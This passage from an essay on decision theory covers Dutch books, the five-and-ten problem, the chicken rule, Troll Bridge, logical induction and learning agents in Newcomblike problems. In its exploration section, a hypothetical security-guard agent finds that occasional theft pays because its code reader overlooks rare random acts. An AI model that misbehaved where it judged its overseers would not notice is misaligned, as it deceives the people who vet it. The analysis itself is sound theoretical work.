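A causal halfer loses money on Hitchcock's bets, and an evidential thirder loses money on Briggs's. The evidential halfer and the causal thirder refuse both waking bets. These two would always accept the same bets, because counting a tails payoff twice has the same effect as thinking tails twice as likely as heads. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) derives the same odds from the Kelly criterion, under which Beauty stakes the share of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Her wealth is multiplied twice after tails, which again gives tails double weight.

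Each of these safe combinations becomes exploitable in some variant of the problem. Korzukhin's Dutch book, which uses a generalised version, exploits the causal thirder. Vincent Conitzer had already devised one against evidential reasoners, whether halfers or thirders. In his variant, Beauty always wakes twice. One coin toss decides whether her first room is white or black, and another decides whether her second is grey or the other of those two colours. When she sees white, both halfers and thirders assign a probability of one third to there being a grey room. If she also thinks that she would accept the same bet in a black room, she counts the payoff twice when there is no grey room, and bets of Briggs's kind make her lose. This argument depends on treating a choice in one room as evidence about a choice in a differently coloured one.

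Hitchcock's bets illustrate Korzukhin's diagnosis. Suppose Beauty is a causal halfer who is certain that she makes the same choice at every waking, and that she accepts. Under CDT she holds her other choice fixed while she varies the present one:

cdt(accept) = ½ × $11 + ½ × (−$18) = −$3.50

cdt(refuse) = ½ × $0 + ½ × (−$9) = −$4.50

Accepting looks better by a dollar because of the −$9 in the second line, which is what she would get if she refused now and accepted at the other waking. She is certain that this doesn't happen. If she compared only the outcomes she considers possible, she would be choosing between −$3.50 and $0.

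*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends causal reasoners in a related case, where two of them each decide whether to open a box. If one person opens their box, the other has a larger expected loss from leaving theirs closed, so opening it is rational. By this argument, Beauty's loss doesn't show that she values things inconsistently, since losing $3.50 is better than losing $4.50. The argument is less convincing when the other person is Beauty herself, using the same rule with the same information.

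Zhang suggests that a causal Beauty who knew about the bets would refuse to take part in the experiment. Refusing would save her money, but the loss she avoids would come from following CDT once she wakes. Zhang also thinks CDT is unsuitable here, partly because Beauty's Tuesday decision is still in the future on Monday. A causalist can reply that the pill prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's, and that only influence matters in CDT.

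Korzukhin's complaint seems compatible with non-dogmatism, even though it is about giving weight to some outcomes that non-dogmatism would not let Beauty rule out. Her certainty that her choices match depends on her brain, or her hardware if she is a program, working the same way both times. A flipped bit on Tuesday could make a program refuse a bet that it had accepted on Monday. Suppose she therefore gives a mismatch a probability of one in a million. Under EDT, this changes the value of the bet by less than a thousandth of a cent, and as a halfer she still refuses. Under CDT, accepting is still better by a dollar, because that comparison doesn't use the probability of a mismatch.

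## Whether an agent may be certain of its own action

A program with access to its own source code can sometimes work out what it will do before it does it. A perfect logical reasoner could hardly avoid this. The output of a deterministic program follows from its code and inputs, and the agent should give probability 1 to whatever follows from what it knows. Every other action then has probability zero. EDT can no longer value those actions, because its formula needs the probability of each state *s* given the action *a*:

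P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = 0/0

The agent knows what to expect from the action it will take, but it has nothing to compare this with. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents with limited logical abilities may have the same problem, since they too can sometimes predict their own actions.

An agent could search for proofs about what each action leads to instead of using probabilities. It would then never have to divide by zero, but it might take $5 when it could have had $10.

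### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that values only money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe a version with two short programs, an agent and a universe, that have access to each other's code. The universe program pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none after a long search, it takes the $10.

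If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it seems obvious that the search will fail and the agent will take the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose the agent's axioms prove S. The search then succeeds, and the agent takes the $5.
2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
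4. So if the axioms prove S, S is true. The agent can prove this much for itself, because the argument uses only the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble for agents that wanted to approve their successors, axioms that prove "if S is provable, then S is true" also prove S.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and S is a true statement about an agent that takes the $5. The agent errs by treating S as a guide to what would have happened if it had taken the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thought doesn't help the agent, because its own choice makes S true.

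The same program is also exploitable. Suppose the agent already owns the ten-dollar bill, and a stranger offers it a five in exchange. The code and the payoffs are the same as before, except that taking the $5 now means accepting the swap. The agent accepts and loses $5.

Changing how the agent searches for proofs doesn't reliably solve the problem. An agent that looks for short proofs first, and acts on the first comparison it finds, will take the $10 here because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But if someone rewrites the universe program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the spurious proof may be the shortest. Making the agent uncertain about its situation often fails too, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can apply the same argument to that 95%.

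People don't seem to have this difficulty. A woman who knows that she will take the $10 may have a strange belief about taking the $5, such as that she would do it only if she had gone blind. That belief does no harm, because the $5 still looks worse. The program's strange belief is about the better option, and keeps it from choosing that option.

### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

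Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn would object to the agent predicting its choice while still making it. Suppose a woman choosing between tea and coffee knows she prefers tea and is certain she will choose rationally. If she has credences about her choice, she must give coffee a probability of zero. Levi argued that coffee is then no longer an option for her, since people can only choose between things they regard as possible. Tea would be her only option, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

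Spohn argued that such credences would be useless for making the choice. Bets can't measure them either. If someone offers the woman a ticket that pays $1 if she drinks tea, she will buy it for 60 cents or even 95 cents, because she can drink tea and collect the dollar. If she slightly preferred coffee, she might still buy the 60-cent ticket and switch to tea. The price she will pay depends on how much she stands to gain and how much she likes each drink, not on how likely she thinks she is to choose tea.

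Włodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek both reject the view that an agent cannot predict its own action while deliberating. The trouble with bets shows only that they are a poor way to measure the agent's probabilities, like Joyce's thermometer. The woman's friends can estimate how likely she is to choose tea, and a minute ago she could too. It is hard to see why she must lose that estimate when she starts to deliberate.

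Credences about one's own acts can also be useful. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses Andy Egan's Murder Lesion, in which you are pointing a gun at a king. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and leaving him alone is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. At first, CDT values shooting at

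0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

But these figures give you only a 28% chance of shooting. If you notice that you now prefer to shoot, you should think you are more likely to shoot, and therefore more likely to have the lesion. Because Joyce requires agents to be maximally informed, he would not let you act on the first figure. He adds that you should be confident that you will do what your beliefs favour. You meet both conditions only when you give the lesion a probability of one half, which makes shooting and refraining both worth 0. Under Joyce's preferred way of updating, you then think you are 40% likely to shoot.

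In Skyrms's model of deliberation, as Joyce presents it, the probability of an act that looks bad early on can't drop straight to zero, because the agent would then stop considering the act. If the agent becomes certain of what it will do, it does so only at the end of deliberation.

In Murder Lesion you never become certain of your action, and this lets Demski's bookie exploit you. Once your beliefs have settled, your probability of having the lesion given that you shoot is 0.875, so shooting has a conditional expectation of −7.5 and a causal expectation of 0. A bet on the difference is worth 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 to you before you choose, but it is worth nothing under CDT while you are choosing. A bookie who sells you the bet and buys it back at half the price can make almost 1.5.

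Levi and Spohn's position would not help the five-and-ten program, which never uses probabilities. Even if programmers don't let a program have credences about its output, it may still be able to prove what the output will be.

### Making certainty impossible

The chicken rule prevents an agent from proving what it will do. Before it compares its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Vladimir Nesov describes this as playing chicken with the universe.

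A five-and-ten agent could follow this rule and otherwise take the action that it can prove pays more. If it proved that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, it could combine this with the fact that taking the $10 pays $10, and conclude that it will not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so it would have proved something false from its axioms. This can't happen if the axioms are sound, so the agent finds only the ordinary proofs and takes the $10.

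Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that has much the same protection without an explicit rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that provably leads to each one. Suppose someone uses it to advise a program that always answers "low", when "medium" would pay 2 and "high" would pay 3. The axioms prove that this program never answers "medium". They therefore prove that if it answers "medium" it gets 3, because a false statement implies anything. The procedure may then recommend "medium", although "high" is better. This can't happen when the procedure chooses for itself. If it proved that it would not choose a policy, it would choose that policy and refute the proof, so consistent axioms allow no such proof.

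An agent with the chicken rule can't rule out any of its options by logic, so if it also satisfies non-dogmatism, it gives each of them a positive probability, and the conditional expectations are all defined. The rule requires the agent to notice simple consequences of what it has proved. Scott Garrabrant warns that an agent that proves theorems in a random order might prove "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". The longer statement would not trigger the rule but could still complete the circular argument.

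Evidential reasoning can also go wrong when every action has positive probability, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a case like the following. Suppose an agent goes left, which is worth 5, unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits and sends it right. Going right is worth 10, but the damage subtracts 100. Since the agent goes right only when damaged, the expected value conditional on going right is −90. The agent therefore keeps going left, although it could have gone right undamaged and received 10.

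Exploration removes this particular error, because the agent then occasionally goes right because of a random draw instead of a fault. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. A variant of the chicken rule can prevent this by making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

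Exploration shows what happens when an agent does something unexpectedly, which can differ from what happens when it does the same thing habitually. Garrabrant's example is a game in which the agent wins 1 if it names the same side of a coin as a predictor. The predictor can't foresee the particular choice, but it knows the agent's probability of naming heads. The predictor names heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that names tails 99% of the time, and explores heads the other 1%, will find that heads always wins and tails always loses. If it therefore switches to naming heads 99% of the time, the predictor switches to tails. The agent does best by naming each side half the time, but it couldn't learn this from either set of results.

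In Demski and Garrabrant's other example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft, so stealing looks profitable whenever the agent explores it. If the agent made stealing part of its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see this and not hire it. Exploration can also be dangerous, because an agent that tries everything will eventually try actions that can't be undone, such as switching itself off.

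### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Perhaps an agent can be certain of its action without any problem, if it has good reasons for choosing that action. Nate Soares has argued that "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent". On this view, an agent considers an action, sees that it would lead to something bad, and so does not take it. Given the agent's code, the story in which it takes that action is now contradictory. Making it contradictory was the purpose of the decision, so it doesn't matter that the story has probability zero.

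Certainty also protects an agent from Demski's bets, though Demski notes that a causalist who relies on this has to give up CDT's usual account of Death in Damascus.

However, the five-and-ten agent could use the same defence. It believes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, and by taking the $5 it makes that outcome inconsistent. Soares's principle works only if the agent already has the right beliefs about what its actions would lead to.

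The philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb case, an objection to functional decision theory, tests the principle in a different way. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box, and she left a note saying so. If she had predicted the other choice, she would not have put a bomb in the box. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

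Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box because it treats the agent's choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor also examined. If that procedure takes the left-hand box even after reading such a note, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left out the bomb, so the agent saves $100. If the agent values its life at $10 trillion, a one in a trillion trillion chance of death costs it only a hundred-billionth of a dollar. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb, so it knows that taking the left-hand box will kill it and taking the other will cost $100. Both CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100.

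The predictor is fallible, so the story in which the agent reads the note, takes the left-hand box and dies is only very improbable, and under non-dogmatism the agent may not treat its death as impossible. If the predictor were infallible, the story would be contradictory, and a defender could say that followers of functional decision theory never face this choice. Because she is fallible, Soares's principle can't settle the case, and the defender has to argue that the agent should choose by the odds as they stood before it read the note. An agent might bind itself in advance for the same reason.

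The two sides also disagree about whom a theory should advise. Philosophers usually ask what a theory recommends to anyone in a given situation, as Demski does when he judges CDT by its advice to agents that explore. Soares prefers to credit a theory for the situations its followers avoid.

### Giving a value to an action with probability zero

An agent that is certain of its choice still needs some value for the alternatives to check that it chose well. Jessica Taylor, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, proposed a form of EDT that provides such a value. An EDT agent that models the whole world must model itself, and that model must contain another model of itself, and so on forever. Taylor avoids this by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle.

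An oracle may give any answer to a question conditional on an event with probability zero. So if an agent is certain that it will take the $5, the oracle can consistently report that the $10 would be worthless, and the agent then takes the $5. But Taylor noticed that this is extremely unstable, because if the agent had even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the $10, the conditional expectation of doing so would be exactly $10. She therefore allows only oracles that are the limit of a sequence of slightly inaccurate ones, each of which gives every action some chance of happening. The $10 is better at every point in the sequence, so the agent takes it. Taylor proved that such an oracle always exists. She compares her requirement to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, where a strategy must still make sense if players occasionally make mistakes.

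The value of an action with probability zero then depends on what else tends to go wrong when the agent takes it by mistake. Suppose a first chooser can take 0 or pass control to a second, who can take ½ or 1. The best plan is to pass control and take 1. But suppose that in 90% of the rare cases where the second chooser would take 1, the first chooser also makes a mistake and takes 0. The expected payoff conditional on the second chooser taking 1 is then only 0.1, so it takes ½. In the limit neither mistake ever happens, but the second chooser still takes ½ when it could have had 1. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* acknowledges this as a serious problem for decisions made in sequence. Someone could also exploit the agent by making the second choice an offer to swap something worth 1 for something worth ½.

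Another approach gives every action at least an infinitesimal probability ε. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a commenter argued that this would stop the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent believed that the $10 was worthless, it would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with probability ε. It would expect 5 − 5ε, but it would actually get

(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 10 = 5 + 5ε

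so its belief would no longer make itself true.

Garrabrant replied that this works only because the commenter had assumed that nothing else depends on the source of the agent's rare actions. Under that assumption, conditioning on such an action is like changing the agent's action from outside, which is what a causal expectation describes. He also constructed a case where two agents with the same code each choose between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If each can prove that the other will make the same choice, the circular argument can return through the other agent. The commenter answered that each agent has its own infinitesimal chance of acting differently, so neither can prove that their choices will match.

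An agent could also have a second set of credences that it uses only for actions its main credences rule out. Ordered sets of credences like these are called lexicographic probabilities. The second set determines what the agent expects from those actions, but the agent can't check those expectations against experience if it never takes the actions.

CDT can value an action with probability zero without any of these additions, because it calculates the value from a model of cause and effect and doesn't divide by the action's probability. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent made to take the $10 would have $10 according to that model. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone has to decide which part of the model counts as the agent's action. A real agent consists of transistors, and some choices take more computation than others and could make it overheat. A model that treats the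 choice as a single switch leaves out these physical effects.

None of these proposals makes Demski's original scheme work, because the agent still won't pay for a bet it is certain will be void. With infinitesimal probabilities, the bookie could make a profit, but only an infinitesimal one.

Demski therefore tried reversing the bets. Take the delivery robot that chooses between a valley road worth 12 and a hill road with a causal expectation of 10. Suppose it is now certain it will take the valley road, and that some method such as Taylor's gives the hill road a conditional expectation of 4. A bookie pays the robot 0.10 to sign a contract under which, if the robot takes the hill road, it owes him the value of the journey minus 7. The robot signs because it is certain it will never owe anything. While the robot is choosing its road, the bookie offers to cancel the contract for 1.

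| Option | Causal value of the journey | Causal value of the contract, or fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road, keep the contract | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Hill road, pay to cancel | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Valley road, keep the contract | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Valley road, pay to cancel | 12 | −1 | 11 |

The robot takes the valley road, keeps the contract and is 0.10 better off, so this is not a Dutch book. But among the options that use the hill road, CDT prefers paying to cancel the contract over keeping it, and a robot that did this would be certain to lose 0.90 on the two trades. By the conditional expectation, the contract was worth 3 to the robot, so it should have kept the contract. Demski considers this a moderately strong argument against letting the two expectations differ, even for actions with probability zero.

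A causalist can reply that the robot loses only if it does something that CDT advises against and that it is certain it will not do. A causalist can also object that the argument assumes 4 is the right conditional expectation for a road the robot never takes, a figure that depends entirely on the method used to supply it. If the bookie paid nothing for the robot's signature, the scheme would become a weak Dutch book, like the one in which the warehouse robot gives away its ticket on the faulty chip.

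### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, based mostly on work by Sam Eisenstat, is a counterexample to a rule that the remedies so far might suggest, that an agent should keep every action's probability above zero and then trust its conditional expectations. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying on the near side is worth 0, and being on the bridge when the troll blows it up is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a stupid reason.

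The agent follows EDT with a version of the chicken rule. If it gives either crossing or staying a probability of zero, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the two are equal. It is certain of everything it can prove. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as crossing for the stupid reason. This can happen only if the agent's reasoning has gone badly wrong, because the agent would be crossing after concluding that it would not.

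Let T be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that T is provable. The agent is then certain of T, so any conditional expectation it has for crossing is −10, which is worse than the 0 it would get by staying.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
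3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if T is provable, T is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, T is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would end in an explosion, so it stays. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion left it only a millionth of a unit worse off, because it sees no chance of crossing safely and getting the reward.

Unlike in the five-and-ten problem, the conditional expectation has a value here, and the agent can't prove that it will stay, because it would have to rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, which sufficiently strong consistent axioms can't do. It therefore gives crossing a positive probability, but only because its reasoning might be broken, so it treats crossing as proof that its reasoning *is* broken. An onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would be right to draw that conclusion, but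 it is a bad reason for the agent to stay. A chess player would make a similar mistake if she saw that sacrificing her queen forced checkmate in four moves, but rejected the move because only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the checkmate.

Troll Bridge differs from a curse argument, although a defender of EDT might call it one because the troll responds to the agent's reasons. A curse makes an agent worse off whatever it does, whereas this agent would gain 10 by crossing for an ordinary reason. As long as the agent's axioms are consistent, the troll never does anything. Someone could also exploit the agent's belief by putting it in a cart that will carry it across unless it pays 5 to get off. The same proof still works, because −5 is better than −10, so the agent pays when it could have stayed in the cart and crossed safely.

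The Troll Bridge puzzle first appeared, without the story of the bridge and the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Garrabrant had conjectured that comparing the lengths of proofs could show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In the counterexample, the agent takes a particular action only if its axioms are inconsistent, and the conjecture gives the wrong result for that action for much the same reason as in Troll Bridge.

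Random exploration doesn't solve the problem either, because the troll can count exploring as another stupid reason to cross. The proof then works much as before. An agent that discovers logical facts gradually might cross safely for years, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

A causal reasoner can cross. It treats the consistency of its axioms as something its choice doesn't affect. If it gives them a one-in-a-million chance of being inconsistent, and supposes that the troll would blow up the bridge in that case, then

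cdt(cross) = 0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × (−10) = 9.99998

Demski points out that such an agent can do this and still keep its causal and conditional expectations equal, as his Dutch book argument requires. Because it crosses for an ordinary reason, its crossing is no longer a sign that its reasoning is broken, and the conditional expectation of crossing is also close to 10. The agent that didn't cross also had equal expectations, so avoiding Demski's bets is not enough to get the right answer. An agent also needs a correct view of what would happen if it crossed, which it can't get from its conditional expectations because they depend on what it is already inclined to do.

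## Whether learning removes the exploitable cases

An agent that follows CDT and buys a box from the seller every day will lose $0.25 a day on average. After a few hundred days, it will have found three out of four boxes empty, whichever ones it chose. Orthodox CDT still recommends a purchase, because the agent knew the seller's accuracy from the start and so learns nothing new from these results. Learning can help only if the agent lets results change the figures it acts on.

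### Allowing some losses

A standard for learners has to permit some losses, because no real agent can be certain of everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. A bookie with a faster computer could always win money from the agent by offering bets on distant digits of π.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a weaker standard. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day a slow process of deduction proves more sentences, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. An outcome counts as possible if the proofs so far have not ruled it out. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no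 efficient trader can exploit it, where a trader is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

The reasoner can therefore lose a thousand bets and still meet the criterion. Suppose that every day it prices two incompatible claims about some program's output at 60 cents each, like the tickets on rain and no rain. A trader who sells it one share of each gains at least 20 cents a day. If this went on forever, the trader's gains would have no limit, so the mispricing has to fade. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument. If the prices never came to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can find, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the reasoner. For the same reason, the reasoner ends up giving a probability of about 10% to a remote digit of π being a 7, if nothing better than guessing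 is possible in the time available.

The traders must also respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in what they buy. This matters for sentences that refer to the reasoner itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Everyone should buy that sentence at 49 cents but sell it at 50. If traders could switch abruptly, no price would balance their orders, but a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer has a similar problem when it prefers whichever box it doesn't expect to take.

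Probability zero is also less final here than it was for the warehouse robot. The reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives positive probability to only finitely many sentences on any day. The rest have probability zero because the reasoner hasn't considered them yet, and it can raise their probabilities later. Non-dogmatism therefore requires only that a sentence's probability not stay at zero unless the sentence can be disproved.

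Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical. Its guarantees apply in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and it assigns probabilities but does not choose actions.

### Actions that become rare

Demski suggested applying the same allowance to decisions. An agent may lose some money to Dutch books, but a bookie with limited computing power shouldn't be able to win without limit.

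This changes how much a disagreement about a rare action matters. On each of the delivery robot's journeys, the bookie could make just under half the difference between its two expectations for the hill road, 10 and 4, multiplied by the probability of that road. Suppose the robot makes one journey a day and the difference never shrinks:

| Probability of the hill road on day *n* | Total loss after 1,000 days | After 1,000,000 days | Upper limit |
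|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 300,000 | none |
| 0.1/n | 2.2 | 4.3 | none |
| 0.1/n² | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the middle row, the probability tends to zero but the loss still has no limit. Whether the loss has a limit depends on whether the daily probabilities add up to a finite number. Their sum is the expected number of times the robot takes the hill road, so the bookie's winnings are unlimited only if that expected number is infinite. In the last row, it is only 0.16 over the robot's entire future.

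Demski thinks the two expectations should converge for any efficiently computable sequence of actions whose probabilities stay above some fixed positive number. He suspects they also converge under the weaker condition that the probabilities have an infinite sum. The expectations could still differ permanently for actions the agent soon stops taking.

### Demski's conjecture

Demski also has a reason to think that disagreements like this won't usually last. He conjectures that a sufficiently farsighted agent's causal and conditional expectations will converge if the agent knows that its environment contains no traps, which are actions that can't be undone. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes environments with traps, where one wrong action can permanently reduce future value.

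He argues that the disagreement gives the agent a reason to experiment. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day and believes that taking one box costs it $1,000. It assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the hypothesis that the conditional expectations are right and one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than taking both, and a single trial would settle the matter. The trial has an expected cost of about $900 today. If the hypothesis is true, the agent gains $979,000 on every later day, which is worth about $98 a day in expectation. An agent that discounts the future by 1% a day values all those later days at about $9,700, so it tries taking one box, while an agent that cares only about today does not.

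The argument seems to need two further assumptions. One is that the answer could change what the agent does. The delivery robot has no reason to check whether the hill road is worth 10 or 4, because the valley road is worth 12. It could keep its mistaken figure while taking the hill road less and less often, and it might lose little in total.

The other is that the agent treats its causal expectations as forecasts, which results can correct. An orthodox causalist facing Newcomb's problem does not treat hers this way. She already expects to find the million on the days when she takes one box, and she explains this by the predictor's skill, so no number of trials will surprise her. Demski would reply that counterfactuals that ignore results in this way are defective, but he and the causalist disagree about exactly this, and the experiment can't settle it.

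Demski accepts that the expectations may differ forever if the agent is short-sighted or fears traps. A robot that suspects a bridge will collapse under it should not drive onto the bridge to compare two estimates. He sees little harm in the difference, since the agent's conditional expectations for the bridge aren't based on experience either. He would still be suspicious of such an agent, because he thinks the expectations never differ in well-informed agents. He has considered making the expectations agree in the agent's initial beliefs, but this might lead it to make the mistake in Troll Bridge.

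### When the environment responds to the policy

A self-driving car could learn whether to drive carefully by choosing a style at random each morning. Other drivers wouldn't know which style it had chosen, so they would treat it the same either way, and careful driving would probably come out ahead. But if the company then made every car careful, people would find out and start cutting in front of them. The experiment couldn't detect this effect of a careful policy, because other drivers didn't know on which days the car was being careful.

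In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) use this example to introduce problems in which rewards depend on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. They study a common kind of learner that estimates each action's value, updates the estimates from the rewards it receives, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

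In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probability *p* of taking only the opaque box and fills that box with probability *p*. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the other box is worth 5.

value of one box = 10p

value of both boxes = 10p + 5

average reward = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But whatever the value of *p*, the learner gets 5 more when it takes both, so it does this more and more often and ends up earning 5. If the predictor instead foresaw each individual choice with fixed accuracy, the learner would find that taking one box earns more, and would learn to do so. So whether this kind of learner behaves like CDT or EDT depends on what the predictor can foresee.

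Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is among the best available given that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate, which they show for several standard methods if the learner tries every action infinitely often. Its probability of exploring can still shrink to zero if it does so slowly enough. If the learner stops exploring altogether, its policy need only meet a weaker condition, that the actions it continues to take are equally good. Any policy of always taking the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing, so a learner that stopped exploring early could by luck keep one-boxing, the better policy.

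The theorem offers some protection from exploitation, although Bell and colleagues do not discuss it in those terms. Suppose the agent can always decline an offer and get exactly $0. Under a ratifiable policy, no action the agent uses can be worth less than declining. So if the agent settles on a policy, it doesn't lose money on average in any single-decision problem of this kind.

The Adversarial Offer is an example. Suppose the seller knows the buyer's probabilities and predicts the buyer's choice by sampling from them. The only ratifiable policy is again to choose each box half the time, which makes money. Some learners can't settle on this policy because, apart from occasional exploration, they always take the action with the highest estimated value. While such a learner is declining, the seller fills both boxes, so a rare exploratory purchase earns $2. If this raises the purchased box's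 average result above zero, the learner starts buying that box deliberately. The seller then leaves it empty, and the learner loses $1 each time until the average falls below zero again. The learner makes about two deliberate purchases for each exploratory one and roughly breaks even. Its purchases become rarer as it explores less.

But a learner may never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, so a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value will keep switching between them. Softmax agents instead give each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and they favour the highest-valued action more strongly as a "temperature" setting falls. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to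 Aleppo two thirds of the time. The agents reliably learned this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

Even softmax agents fail to settle on a policy in some problems. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which an agent that comes close to the only ratifiable policy tends to move away from it. They proved that the agent almost surely never settles. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors when a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. In their simulations, learners that nearly always took the action with the highest estimated value switched between rock, paper and scissors in longer and longer cycles. The theorem does not cover these cases because it applies only to learners that settle.

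A follow-up, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), takes these failures as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of individual actions. Its agent judges a policy by the lowest expected value that its beliefs allow, much like the cautious buyer who considered a range of probabilities and declined both boxes. The implementation handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which the situation is the same every time.

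### Testing what each hypothesis promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, prove a more direct guarantee against exploitation. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it makes a choice and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a certain reward. The agent must satisfy two requirements:

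- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the total shortfall between its promises and the actual rewards must grow without limit.

They illustrate this with a simplified adversarial offer. A safe option pays ½, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same decision and 0 otherwise. A perfect reasoner that chose deterministically would contradict itself, because if it knew it would take the safe option, it would know that the risky one was worth 1 and take that instead.

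The learning agent avoids the contradiction because it considers only the rewards it actually receives. One of its hypotheses recommends the safe option and promises a reward of ½. The safe option always yields that reward, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and its own estimate must eventually be at least ½. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must receive at least ½ on average, which it can do only by taking the safe option nearly every time.

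More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least a certain amount whenever chosen, it earns at least that amount on average in the long run. The same reasoning leads the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This long-run guarantee holds however much computing power the exploiter has, whereas logical induction protects a reasoner only from efficient traders.

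In another respect it is weaker than logical induction, because the theorem rules out a lasting average loss but allows the total loss to grow without limit. Suppose another hypothesis recommends the risky option and promises a reward of 1. The agent's estimates keep falling below 1, so it must test this hypothesis infinitely often, and it loses ½ on each test compared with the safe option. If it ran the tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would have lost only 10 after a million rounds, but the loss would keep growing.

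The agent doesn't need random exploration. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the hypotheses bid for control in an auction. Each bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, and must then save up from a small allowance before it can win again. Its recommendation never becomes impossible, though the agent follows it less and less often.

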